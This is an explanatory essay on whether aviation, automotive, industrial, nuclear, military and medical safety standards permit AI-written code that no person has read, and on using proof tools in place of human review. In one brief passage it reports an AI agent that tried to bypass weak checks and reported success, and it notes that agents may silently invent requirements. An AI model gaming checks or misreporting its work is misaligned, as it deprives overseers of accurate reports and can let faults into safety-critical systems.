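Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for a team to use its output without fully checking it. According to Pothon and Ochem, a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or eliminates a process and nobody verifies its output. The team then checks the tool instead of everything it produces.

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this at five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the tool's role and on the software it is used for:

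| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and its result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks something | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The first row is much stricter because a tool that writes code can put a fault into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only fail to detect one. At TQL-1, the tool's developers have to treat it almost as if it were Level A software, with requirements, a design, and tests that cover its code.

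Even the lighter qualification levels take work. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a model checker for C and other languages, lists what the tool's developers would have to do before an aircraft maker could rely on its results. They would have to document what the tool does and where its coverage ends, plan its verification, record and resolve its faults, and make sure every project used the qualified version. They might also have to requalify it after each release that changed its capabilities, which is hard for a research tool that changes often.

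### Compilers and code generators

Martin defended not reading agents' code by saying that he didn't read a compiler's output either. Aviation engineers don't usually read it, but they verify it by running their tests on the compiled program, so the tests can catch faults introduced by the compiler as well as programmers' mistakes. Under DO-178C, a compiler is acceptable for a particular product once the compiled product has passed verification, so the compiler itself normally needs no qualification.

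Compilers sometimes add instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code, such as a check on the size of a list. At Level A, the company must also find these additions and verify them separately. These precautions are sensible, given that Yang and Chen's team found bugs in every conventional compiler they tested that made it generate incorrect code.

Some code generators fit Martin's comparison much better. In model-based development, engineers draw the control logic as a diagram and a generator turns it into C. If the generator isn't qualified, the team has to check the C as if a person had written it. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) gives an example from a drone. The researchers were aiming for Level B, so they checked the generated code with a commercial analyser, measured how much of it their tests ran, and used ESBMC to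 look for violations of safety properties.

A team that uses a qualified generator can drop much of this checking. SCADE KCG, a commercial generator for flight controls and similar software, is available with the evidence for TQL-1. Engineers review the diagram and can skip reviewing the C code generated from it, but they still test the compiled program. Aviation therefore accepts source code that nobody reads, even at Level A, but only because the diagram has an exact meaning and the generator's makers have shown that the generated code preserves it.

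An agent working from an ordinary request has neither advantage, because it has to guess at whatever the user didn't specify, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out.

The comparison improves if the agent works from DO-178C's low-level requirements. These leave much less to guess because they have to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. But somebody has to write and check them, and if an agent writes them too, it will make the same guesses while writing the requirements.

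### Qualifying the checker instead of the model

The simplest way to use a language model under DO-178C is to leave it unqualified. The model writes the code, and the company verifies all of it as it would a new employee's work. The standard doesn't forbid this. But if people do the verifying, the company saves only the time spent writing code, and its reviewers still can't check code as fast as an agent writes it.

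The alternative is to qualify the model so that the company can skip some checks. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that a code-generating model would need the strictest kind of qualification, and each new version would have to be requalified. Qualification is slow and expensive, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Seres calls qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs".

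People often cite varying output as the main obstacle, and Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, objects that a model's probabilistic results don't fit a process built around predictability. A determined company could probably deal with this and with frequent model updates by downloading a model with public weights, keeping the same version for ten years, and running it so that the same request always produced the same code. Avionics companies already keep old compiler versions for years.

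A frozen model would still make errors, though it would repeat the same error whenever it was given the same input. The harder problem is that qualification at TQL-1 starts from requirements for the tool. The makers of a code generator can specify the C code that each diagram symbol should produce, then test every symbol. Nobody can write a comparable list for a model that accepts any request in English, or trace its billions of weights to requirements. This obstacle will remain however good the models become, unless regulators agree to qualify tools on a different basis, such as measured error rates.

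A company can avoid the problem by qualifying the tool that checks the code. An agent that writes a function can stay unqualified if a proof tool verifies that the function meets its low-level requirements. The proof tool needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also uses the tool's results to drop other work at Level A or B. This is the most promising route for unread code in aviation because nobody has to trust the model.

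*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that worked this way, although it produced security software, not avionics. AI agents wrote the software in SPARK, a proof language that aircraft makers also use. The proof tool, GNATprove, proved 49,280 conditions, and supervising the work cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

GNATprove proved full correctness only for selected cryptographic functions. For the rest, it proved only that the code would not fail with errors such as overflow. It missed some defects, which the team resolved through tests with known answers, trials with other software, and human review of the specifications. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

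In November 2026 AdaCore promoted a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs and links to requirements. The announcement, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, has the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". AdaCore also sells the proof tool, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

### A Level A function without a code reader

For example, an agent might write a function in SPARK that limits how far the elevator, the hinged surface on an airliner's tail, can move. The pilot needs large movements to land at low speed, but a large movement at high speed could break the aircraft. The function takes the pilot's command and the airspeed and returns a command within the limit for that speed.

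Synopsys groups the 71 objectives of DO-178C by process. The table shows roughly how a company might divide them between tools and people if it wanted nobody to read the code.

| Process | Objectives | What tools, tests or proofs could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and development | 14 | Produce code and draft documents | Choose the methods and write or approve the requirements |
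| Checking requirements | 7 | Find contradictions, if the notation is formal | Decide whether the requirements are right for the aircraft |
| Checking the design | 13 | Prove that low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones and check data flow | Judge whatever the company hasn't written formally |
| Checking code and its integration | 9 | Prove compliance, check coding rules, and find overflow | Examine exceptions to the rules and evidence about timing |
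| Testing the compiled program | 5 | Run tests on the real processor | Choose test conditions and check the test equipment |
| Checking the tests | 9 | Measure coverage and compare results | Explain failures and any code the tests didn't reach |
| Configuration, quality and dealing with the regulator | 14 | Keep records and versions | Audit the work and answer to the regulator |

Proof is strongest for the source-code objectives, in the fourth row. If the low-level requirements are conditions written in SPARK, GNATprove can check the code against them directly. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that engineers no longer need to inspect code verified this way.

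For the elevator function, that could be true of the first objective. Correct code can still break the coding standard, so compliance with the standard needs a separate check. For that reason, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a static analyser to check AI-written C++ against MISRA's rules. Other tools can check how much memory the function uses and how data passes through it. Evidence about timing usually comes from measurements on the real processor.

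DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows a company to replace some low-level tests with proofs. Since those proofs are about source code, the company has to show that the compiled program still has the proven properties. It must also still test the program on the aircraft's own hardware.

People are hardest to replace in the second row. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* omits the objectives for checking requirements from its tables because they don't depend on the company's tools. Suppose nobody has specified what the limiter should do when it loses the airspeed reading. Applying the high-speed limit may leave the pilot unable to raise the nose enough to land, while applying the low-speed limit could let a sharp movement break the aircraft. Choosing between them takes knowledge of the whole aircraft, including whether it has another source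 of airspeed.

DO-178C has a procedure for such choices. A requirement that doesn't come from a higher one is called a derived requirement, and the software team has to pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. An agent that fills the gap in effect creates a derived requirement, but it may not tell anyone. A person reading the code might notice, but without a reader, the company would have to rely on tracing every part of the code to a requirement and investigating any part that didn't match.

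A function this simple might not need a proof. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists exhaustive input testing among DO-178C's alternative methods. If the command and the airspeed are each 16-bit numbers and the function stores nothing between calls, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer testing a million per second could check every output against the table of limits in about 72 minutes. The method becomes impractical when the output also depends on earlier inputs, as it does in most flight controls.

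So the text of DO-178C does not rule out Level A code that no person has read. It is less certain that a regulator would approve such code. Pothon and Ochem warn that acceptance depends on the project and that one auditor may want more justification than another. They advise companies to discuss any new method with the authority early.

### What regulators have said

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed AI tools in a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. A company that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI tools used by any approved aviation organisation, not just coding agents.

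This is essentially the rule that DO-178C already applies to other tools, so AI gets no exemption or extra burden. EASA did not say that a person has to do the verifying. Some people in the industry describe the rule more strictly. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) says that companies must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without "full manual verification". The word "manual" is wrong because it would mean that a proof could never replace a human reader, and DO-178C explicitly lets tools do equivalent work.

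EASA's paper contributes to an international discussion and is not binding. The agency's main work on AI concerns systems that operate in aircraft or assist the people who run them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. The new version adds guidance on more AI techniques and on advanced automation in which no person may be present. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which Waller presented on the agency's behalf, includes trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the plan for 2024 to 2027. Formal rules will take longer. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency still had to respond to comments on its first proposal in September, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

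The FAA's circular accepts DO-178C together with DO-330 and DO-333, so the same routes are open in the United States. It dates from 2017, before coding agents existed, and makes no special provision for them. Under the circular, companies should make any of the data listed in the standard available on request, including source code. An FAA engineer could therefore be the first person to read an agent's code, whereas the FDA, as Innolitics noted, never sees a medical device's code.

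Charrier, who works for the avionics software supplier Wind River, said at a workshop in June 2026, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". This is a fair description of cases where a company wants certification credit for an AI tool's own judgement, such as an AI review of code. But the human does not necessarily have to read source code. If a qualified proof tool checks the code, people could spend their time on the requirements and the tests.

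### The next standard

A new standard is close, but it probably won't settle the question. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International have been developing the standard, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), in a joint committee created in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

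ED-324 covers aeronautical systems "implemented with machine learning". EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its subject as AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment. That description doesn't cover a coding agent that writes ordinary code but isn't embedded in the equipment itself. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also deals with AI inside the aircraft, for uses such as collision avoidance. Until somebody revises or supplements DO-330, companies will have to apply rules written for conventional tools to coding agents.

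AI-written code may already be running on aircraft. No objective in DO-178C depends on whether a person or a model wrote a line, and a company that fully verifies an agent's code does not need to qualify the agent as a tool. The company would describe its tools in plans that the regulator can see, but those plans are seldom public. The certification projects that EASA discusses openly concern AI systems on board the aircraft, such as the traffic detection system mentioned in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

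## Cars, power stations, factories and weapons

Many industries outside aviation base their safety rules on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024) links the standard to others for cars, railways, lifts and gas burners. None of these standards was written with coding agents in mind, and they differ in how strongly they call for a person to read the code.

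### Braking software in a car

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), carmakers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it could happen) and by controllability (how well people could avoid harm). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous and independent the work has to be. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest.

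A function that turns pressure on the brake pedal into force at each wheel gets the top rating on all three scales, because people may die if it fails on a motorway, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and few drivers could recover. Those ratings give ASIL D, and a rating one step lower on any one scale would give ASIL C. Most of a car's radio scores too low for any ASIL, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for it, and nobody has to read its code as long as it can't interfere with the brakes.

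For software that has an ASIL, the carmaker needs evidence about each component. ISO 26262 lists methods for checking code and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each level. At ASIL D it highly recommends inspection, static analysis and tests derived from the requirements, but it only recommends formal proof. A company may leave out a highly recommended method if it can justify the combination it uses instead. An assessor would want to know why a team had replaced inspection with proof, which has the lower grade. The team might well have a good answer, because the grades date from 2018, when proofs were far more expensive.

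### When the agent needs qualification

Under ISO 26262, whether a tool needs qualification depends on two judgements. The first, tool impact, is whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the car or hide one, which is clearly possible for an agent writing brake code. The second, tool error detection, is how likely the company is to catch the error, from TD1 (very likely) to TD3. If a tool can affect safety, TD1 gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains that qualification is mandatory for TCL2 and TCL3 tools but unnecessary for TCL1 tools.

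To choose the TD level, engineers list the errors the tool could make and the step that would catch each one. For the brake function, part of the list might look like this:

| Possible error | People inspect the code and write the tests | Nobody reads the code and the agent writes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a coding rule | A static analyser reports it | A static analyser reports it |
| Reads the pedal pressure in the wrong unit | A test shows the wrong force | The tests may use the same wrong unit |
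| Ignores a failed wheel sensor | An inspector may notice the missing case | Nothing catches it unless a requirement mentions it |
| Adds a feature nobody requested | An inspector asks what it is for | The agent may have tested the feature too |

With inspection and separately written tests, the carmaker could argue for TD1. With neither, it would struggle to defend anything better than TD3. According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, TCL1 covers tools whose potential errors the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect. So code review may be what allows a carmaker to use an unqualified agent. If the carmaker stops reviewing, it has to qualify the agent or find another check that catches the same errors.

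Qualifying the agent would be hard. ISO 26262 recognises four methods, according to a summary by the toolmaker TASKING. For ASIL D, it highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. It less strongly recommends relying on a record of successful use or an evaluation of how the tool was developed, so successful use by millions of programmers would count for less than it might at ASIL A.

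Validation requires a description of what the tool should do. According to a presentation from the compiler project LLVM (2025), the description has to include the tool's inputs and outputs, its behaviour under abnormal conditions, and its known issues with a workaround for each. A compiler team can write that version 12 mishandles a certain kind of loop and tell users to avoid it. Nobody can write a useful list of known issues for a language model, because a small change in the wording of a request may produce a different error.

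As in aviation, it is more practical to leave the agent unqualified and rely on an independent checker, such as a qualified proof tool. That could support TD1 for errors that would make the proof fail, but it wouldn't help with the failed wheel sensor if the specification also left it out. MathWorks' *IEC Certification Kit Supported Standards and Products*, which covers certified conventional tools, similarly warns that qualified tools do not ensure the safety of the software.

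### What car companies are doing

Carmakers have published little about using agents for safety-related code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* mentions that Amazon used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota, but COBOL is a language for business systems rather than safety-related systems such as brakes.

The supplier AUMOVIO is a better example of current practice. Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that developers there review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before adding it to the shared code. Comments in the code cite requirement numbers, and the team's software looks up the full text of each requirement and gives it to the model. In one example, marked ASIL D, the requirement is to check that an engine's speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The model therefore doesn't have to guess the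 limits, and a reviewer or a test can check the code against the same numbers.

AUMOVIO kept human review in its trial. The pattern-matching checker used in the trial excludes any rule that depends on how data moves between functions, so Zinovyeva's team says production use still needs established analysers.

Cars also get less outside scrutiny than aircraft. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to follow ISO 26262. The United Nations braking rules used in Europe and elsewhere are stricter. They require the manufacturer to outline the architecture of complex electronic systems and identify the design methods and tools, so an approval authority should at least learn that an agent wrote the code. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers the behaviour of AI elements within the vehicle, according to BSI's *Road vehicles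 — Safety and artificial intelligence*, so it doesn't settle how to treat an agent that writes the code.

### Factories and process plants

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a rugged computer that runs machinery such as a press or a chemical reactor. If a guard opens or the pressure rises too high, a safety function must stop the machine or close a valve. IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

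Those figures apply to the whole safety function. EL-Sayed, who works for the certification company UL Solutions, says that engineers can only assess software qualitatively, so the SIL determines which methods they should use. The standard's current edition, from 2010, requires each module of code to be reviewed, which is a more explicit requirement for review than any in DO-178C. If an automatic tool produced the code, the rules for tools also apply.

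IEC 61508 can also require more separation between developer and reviewer than aviation, where both may report to the same manager. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, highly recommends at least an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 3 it advises against relying on an independent person alone and recommends a separate department or organisation. The guide says that reviewers must be competent and defines independence in terms of people, departments and organisations. A second AI agent does not fit those definitions, though an outside organisation could presumably use one.

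The same guide quotes three levels of rigour from the standard, rising from field trials and tests based on judgement to formal proof. At SIL 4, developers should aim for the highest level available. A controls company that wanted to replace some of its code reading with proof would have a stronger case under this standard than under ISO 26262.

IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the running program, such as a text editor.
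- T2 tools test or check the program, so they can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce something that can end up in the running program, such as a compiler.

A coding agent that writes the program is a T3 tool, so the company needs evidence that the agent conforms to its specification or documentation. EL-Sayed notes that each new version needs qualifying. If the same agent only drafts requirements, it might count as T1 and need no qualification. EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition for not requiring any analysis of the risk from a T1 tool, even where its errors could affect safety. For example, an agent could do as much harm by leaving a pressure limit out of the requirements as by leaving it out of the code.

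A third edition should deal with some of this. In the draft that EL-Sayed describes, the evidence required for a tool depends on what the tool does, how much its use matters to safety, and where its errors would show up. For a tool that writes code, at the highest safety impact, the draft sets these levels:

| Where the company would catch the tool's errors | Confidence level required |
|---|---|
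| In the tool's own input or output, such as the source code | 1 |
| In something derived from it, such as the compiled program | 3 |
| Neither | 4 |

At level 4, the highly recommended evidence includes the tool's architecture and tests of its individual modules. No AI company could supply these for a language model in any ordinary sense. At level 1, the company mainly needs a plan for using the tool and good user documentation. A team that tested only the compiled program would therefore need much more evidence about the agent than a team that also checked the source code, whether by reading it or by proof.

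The IEC draft that went out for a vote, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), makes its annex on tools compulsory, but for AI it only refers to outside guidance. The IEC registered the final text in June 2026.

Research on AI-written controller programs is at an earlier stage than these rules assume. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite LLM4PLC, a 2024 system that combined fine-tuning (further training of the model) with repeated verification of the code. This raised the success rate from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Current models would surely do better. Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues (2025) describe a project with Siemens Austria in which AI agents carry out functional-safety tasks, including writing test code for PLCs. One of the project's aims, not yet achieved, is "certification-level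 performance".

Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* raises a different problem. IEC 61508 lists 16 desirable properties of safety software, including completeness and freedom from ambiguity, which are supposed to result from a rigorous development process. An agent can produce code that looks complete even though nobody has worked out what completeness would mean for the machine in question.

Factories have a large advantage over aircraft because most of their machines can stop. A process plant also usually keeps its safety system separate from the controller that runs production. An agent could write the production program, and if that program overfilled a tank, the safety system would close the valve. People could then focus their code review on the safety system, which is often quite small.

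### The draft ISO/IEC rules for AI tools

IEC 61508 will rely on outside guidance from a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* names it alongside an earlier report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the new specification will cover the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", so it will apply to coding agents as well as AI inside a product. Charrier says the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

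The appendix's proposed requirements are not yet public. ISO lists all three parts as committee drafts, and the comment period for the third closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). The best indication of the approach is the earlier report, available in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

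The report classifies AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can justify the technology. A coding agent belongs at usage level B, which covers AI used only during development. For Class I technology, existing safety standards are enough, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, according to the report, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

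A large language model looks most like Class III, since existing standards don't cover it and nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements. Under a strict reading, there would be no accepted way to rely on a coding agent. But the C program that the agent writes is ordinary software, which engineers can develop and review under existing standards. The appendix will be useful to the extent that it specifies whether an assessor should classify the agent or the program, and whether proving the program correct makes the agent's class irrelevant.

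*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 paper from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, objected that this kind of scheme rates AI used in development as less critical without considering how dangerous the product is. An agent writing code for a garage door would be at the same usage level as one writing code for a chemical reactor. Companies could correct for that by applying the scheme together with SILs, as the new specification intends.

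Railway standards are changing more cautiously. CENELEC's draft amendment *Railway Applications* (2026) encourages companies to explore AI tools in railway software that is not safety-critical.

### Nuclear protection systems

A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they pass a limit. Regulators examine its software more closely than software in any of the industries above. Guidance from the British regulator, ONR, says it is widely accepted that safety assessment cannot be limited to verifying and testing the code, because the methods used to specify, design and write it also matter. This is a problem for the argument that good enough proofs make the author irrelevant, since a company that uses an AI agent can document the instructions it gave but not how the model arrived at a particular line.

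British regulators look for evidence both that the developer worked to a high standard and that a separate team has examined the finished product. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the separate examination included mathematical analysis of the source code and a comparison of the compiled program with the source. IEC 60880, the international standard for the most important nuclear software, likewise calls for a verification team managed separately from the developers.

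In the United States, part of this is law. Federal quality rules for reactors have long required that "individuals or groups" other than the original designers verify a design. They may do so by review, alternative calculations or testing, so the rule doesn't require anyone to read code. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting its regulations since a presidential order in May 2025, and the requirement may change.

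The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024, mainly about systems that would do a job at a nuclear site. They advise companies to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. None of the three seems to have published a rule on AI agents that write conventional code.

How reliable the code must be depends heavily on what else can stop the reactor. Suppose an emergency requires a shutdown once a year, and the target is no more than one failed shutdown in 10 million years. If software is the only protection, it may fail in no more than one in 10 million emergencies. Showing this with 99% confidence requires about 46 million tests without a failure, which would take 87 years at one test a minute.

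With a second shutdown system made of relays and wiring that fails once in 10,000 demands, the software can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, provided the two systems fail independently. Checking the software against that target takes 4,600 tests, or just over three days at a test a minute. The relays run no software, so no coding error can affect both systems. Sizewell B's software could have such a modest target because the plant has a hard-wired backup.

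The backup doesn't remove every risk. Both systems might depend on the same sensor or use the same miscalculated temperature limit. A backup may also cover only the more likely emergencies, and it can't prevent the software from opening a valve that should stay closed. Still, it reduces the testing the software needs from an impossible amount to a few days' work, which isn't an option for an airliner because it can't simply switch off in flight.

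### Grid control

In North America, power grid operators must follow cybersecurity standards set by the reliability organisation NERC. For the most important control systems, they have to test software changes before installing them and confirm that software came from its stated supplier. The standards don't require anyone to read the source code, and they barely address whether the software calculates the right thing.

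The blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows what such rules can miss. A race condition silently disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realise their lines were failing. The supplier, GE, later said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. By EL-Sayed's formula, that supports a failure rate of at most one per million hours, with 95% confidence. Engineers found the fault only after searching through a very large amount of code and data for weeks.

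The alarms did not control the power lines, so ranking software by how directly it controls equipment might have exempted the alarm code from human review. The investigation also depended on people being able to understand the program. If an AI agent had written it and nobody had read it, the engineers would first have had to learn how it worked.

### Translating old military code

Armed forces keep weapons and vehicles for decades, often with software in languages that few programmers still know, which makes translation by AI attractive. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that the company Code Metal raised $125 million to rewrite defence code with AI. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Translating All C to Rust, which combines language models with conventional program analysis. It aims to produce Rust code of the quality and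 style that a skilled programmer would write.

That goal makes equivalence harder to show. In a literal translation, each part of the new program corresponds to a part of the old one. Good Rust often has a different structure, so testers have to compare what the programs do as a whole. They can run both on the same inputs, or try to prove that both always give the same result.

For some inputs, the old program has no right answer to compare with the new program's. For example, an old C program that reads past the end of a list may have carried on for years with whatever value it found. Ordinary Rust detects the mistake and stops the program or that part of it. On an office computer, stopping is usually better, but in a missile's guidance system it could be worse than continuing with a slightly wrong number. A test of equivalence can only show that the programs differ, so somebody has to decide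 what the new one should do.

The same essay describes an AI-rewritten encryption library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key. The library gives correct results and passes every test, but an enemy who measured the delays might work out the key. The essay's remedy is to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key, since an ordinary proof that the old and new versions give the same outputs wouldn't show this.

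A faithful translation also keeps the old program's faults. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. An hour-long test comparing the old code with a perfect translation would have found no difference, and the clock error after an hour would have been too small to notice.

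### Who accepts the risk of a weapon

The main American standard for system safety in defence is MIL-STD-882E. Under it, engineers give software a criticality index from 1 to 5, based on the worst harm it could contribute to and how much control it has. Software that could cause a catastrophe before a person has time to intervene has an index of 1.

| Index | Safety work on the software |
|---|---|
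| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and test in depth |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test in depth |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests |
| 5 | None, because the software has no effect on safety |

The standard requires safety analysis of the code only at index 1, and it doesn't specify that a person must do this by reading the code. At index 2, which can include software that could contribute to deaths, a contractor could in principle satisfy these tasks without reading the translated code. The contract or another standard may require more.

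The biggest difference from civil aviation is that the military can formally accept the risk of incomplete work, an option an airline doesn't have with Level A software. If a project skips the tasks for index 1, it records the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager then has to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. Under long-standing Pentagon policy, the acquisition chief of the military service decides on high risks, a program executive officer on serious ones, and the program manager on the rest. A senior person at least has to put their name to the decision, though the people who would be hurt are more likely to be soldiers or civilians near the weapon.

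### Which barriers are legal

| Use | Main barrier to unread code | How a company might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | Legal: the plant needs a licence, and the regulator judges the development process as well as the code | Persuade the regulator before building |
| Factory safety functions | Standards: IEC 61508 calls for review of every module | Argue that proof or another method is at least as good |
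| Car brakes | Standards: ISO 26262 highly recommends inspection at ASIL D | Justify a different combination of methods |
| Military software with index 1 | Evidence: the project has to analyse the code | Analyse it with tools, or have a senior official accept the risk |
| Grid control and car radios | Evidence, mostly set by the company or its customers | Test the software and keep it away from anything more dangerous |

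None of the laws described here explicitly requires a person to read source code. The American nuclear rule comes closest, but it specifies who verifies a design, not how. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI agent could count as one of the rule's "individuals or groups".

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will let a national authority demand the source code or programming logic of a machine's safety software, provided the authority gives its reasons and needs the code or logic to check compliance. A manufacturer could still sell a machine whose code nobody had read, but it might have to explain that code to an inspector.

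The barriers in standards are stronger in practice than they are formally. IEC 61508 is voluntary in most settings, but customers write it into contracts, and after an accident a court may use it to judge what a careful company would have done. Even following it closely gives a company no immunity. According to the 61508 Association's guide, British safety inspectors who helped with the work are not bound to accept its assessments as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

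## Medicine and finance

Medical device rules require manufacturers to verify their software but mostly let them choose how. Financial rules are unusual in mentioning code review by name, but the two most specific ones seem to allow review by a machine.

### IEC 62304's safety classes

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The FDA recognises it, and European manufacturers use it to show that they comply with EU law. The manufacturer first puts its software into one of three classes. According to MathWorks, the class depends on the worst hazardous situation that a malfunction could cause, after allowing for safeguards outside the software.

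| Class | Worst result of a failure | What the manufacturer has to do with the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Write it and test the whole system against its requirements |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also divide it into units and verify each one |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for each unit and verify it against stricter criteria |

The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so it can get a lower safety class by adding a safeguard outside the software, but not by showing that its agent writes unusually reliable code. The Therac-20, a radiation machine that preceded the Therac-25, had some of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks blocked the beam, so the faults usually just blew a fuse. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection.

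No class explicitly requires a person to read the code. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the standard, requires a company to complete a task but does not specify which part of the company performs it. Class A does not require manufacturers to verify individual units, so they can leave the code unread as long as the system passes its tests.

Classes B and C are less clear. Hitex's *Software unit verification in IEC 62304* says that the standard requires manufacturers to verify units but doesn't explain exactly how. Hitex adds that tools can check some acceptance criteria, while others usually need a manual check such as a review. LDRA's criteria include event order, data flow, fault handling and memory management. A static analyser or a proof could cover much of memory management. Event order is harder to check, because somebody has to know the right order before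 a tool can check it.

A manufacturer that verifies units by testing must also evaluate whether the test procedures are correct. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment judged assertions poorly, so a team that reads tests instead of code could have trouble doing this.

A second edition is progressing slowly. IEC's *Health software* lists it as a committee draft. IntuitionLabs reports that the draft would reduce the three classes to two and that publication may slip to 2029. Until it is published, manufacturers will be applying the 2006 text, amended in 2015, to the agents available at the time.

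### Software of unknown provenance

Most medical devices contain software that their manufacturer didn't write. The IEC 62304 standard calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* lists examples such as operating systems, databases, libraries and even code from another project in the same company. The term also covers existing software without adequate development records.

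When manufacturers use software of unknown provenance (SOUP), they don't have to read its source code, which they often can't obtain. At Classes B and C, they must state what the component has to do and what it needs to run, then check any published list of its faults for ones that could cause harm. The argument for treating an agent's code as SOUP is weak. An agent that writes code for a particular device has developed it for medical use, and if the records are missing, the manufacturer failed to keep them. The amended standard also rules out treating a device's entire software system as SOUP, and nobody publishes a list of known faults for code that exists in only one product.

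A prototype that a researcher made with AI years earlier would fit the definition better, at least as one component of a larger system. Any outside package that an agent adds to the program would also fit better. The manufacturer needs an automatic inventory of these packages, because an agent can add one without mentioning it. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015) introduced the legacy software rules for software designed before the current version of the standard, so they don't help here.

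StarFish Medical also compares AI-written code to an outside component, but one without documentation, and draws a much stricter conclusion. It tells developers to discard any code they don't understand, even if it works, because they could not maintain it and it might do something they haven't noticed. Following this rule would prevent a company from releasing unread code.

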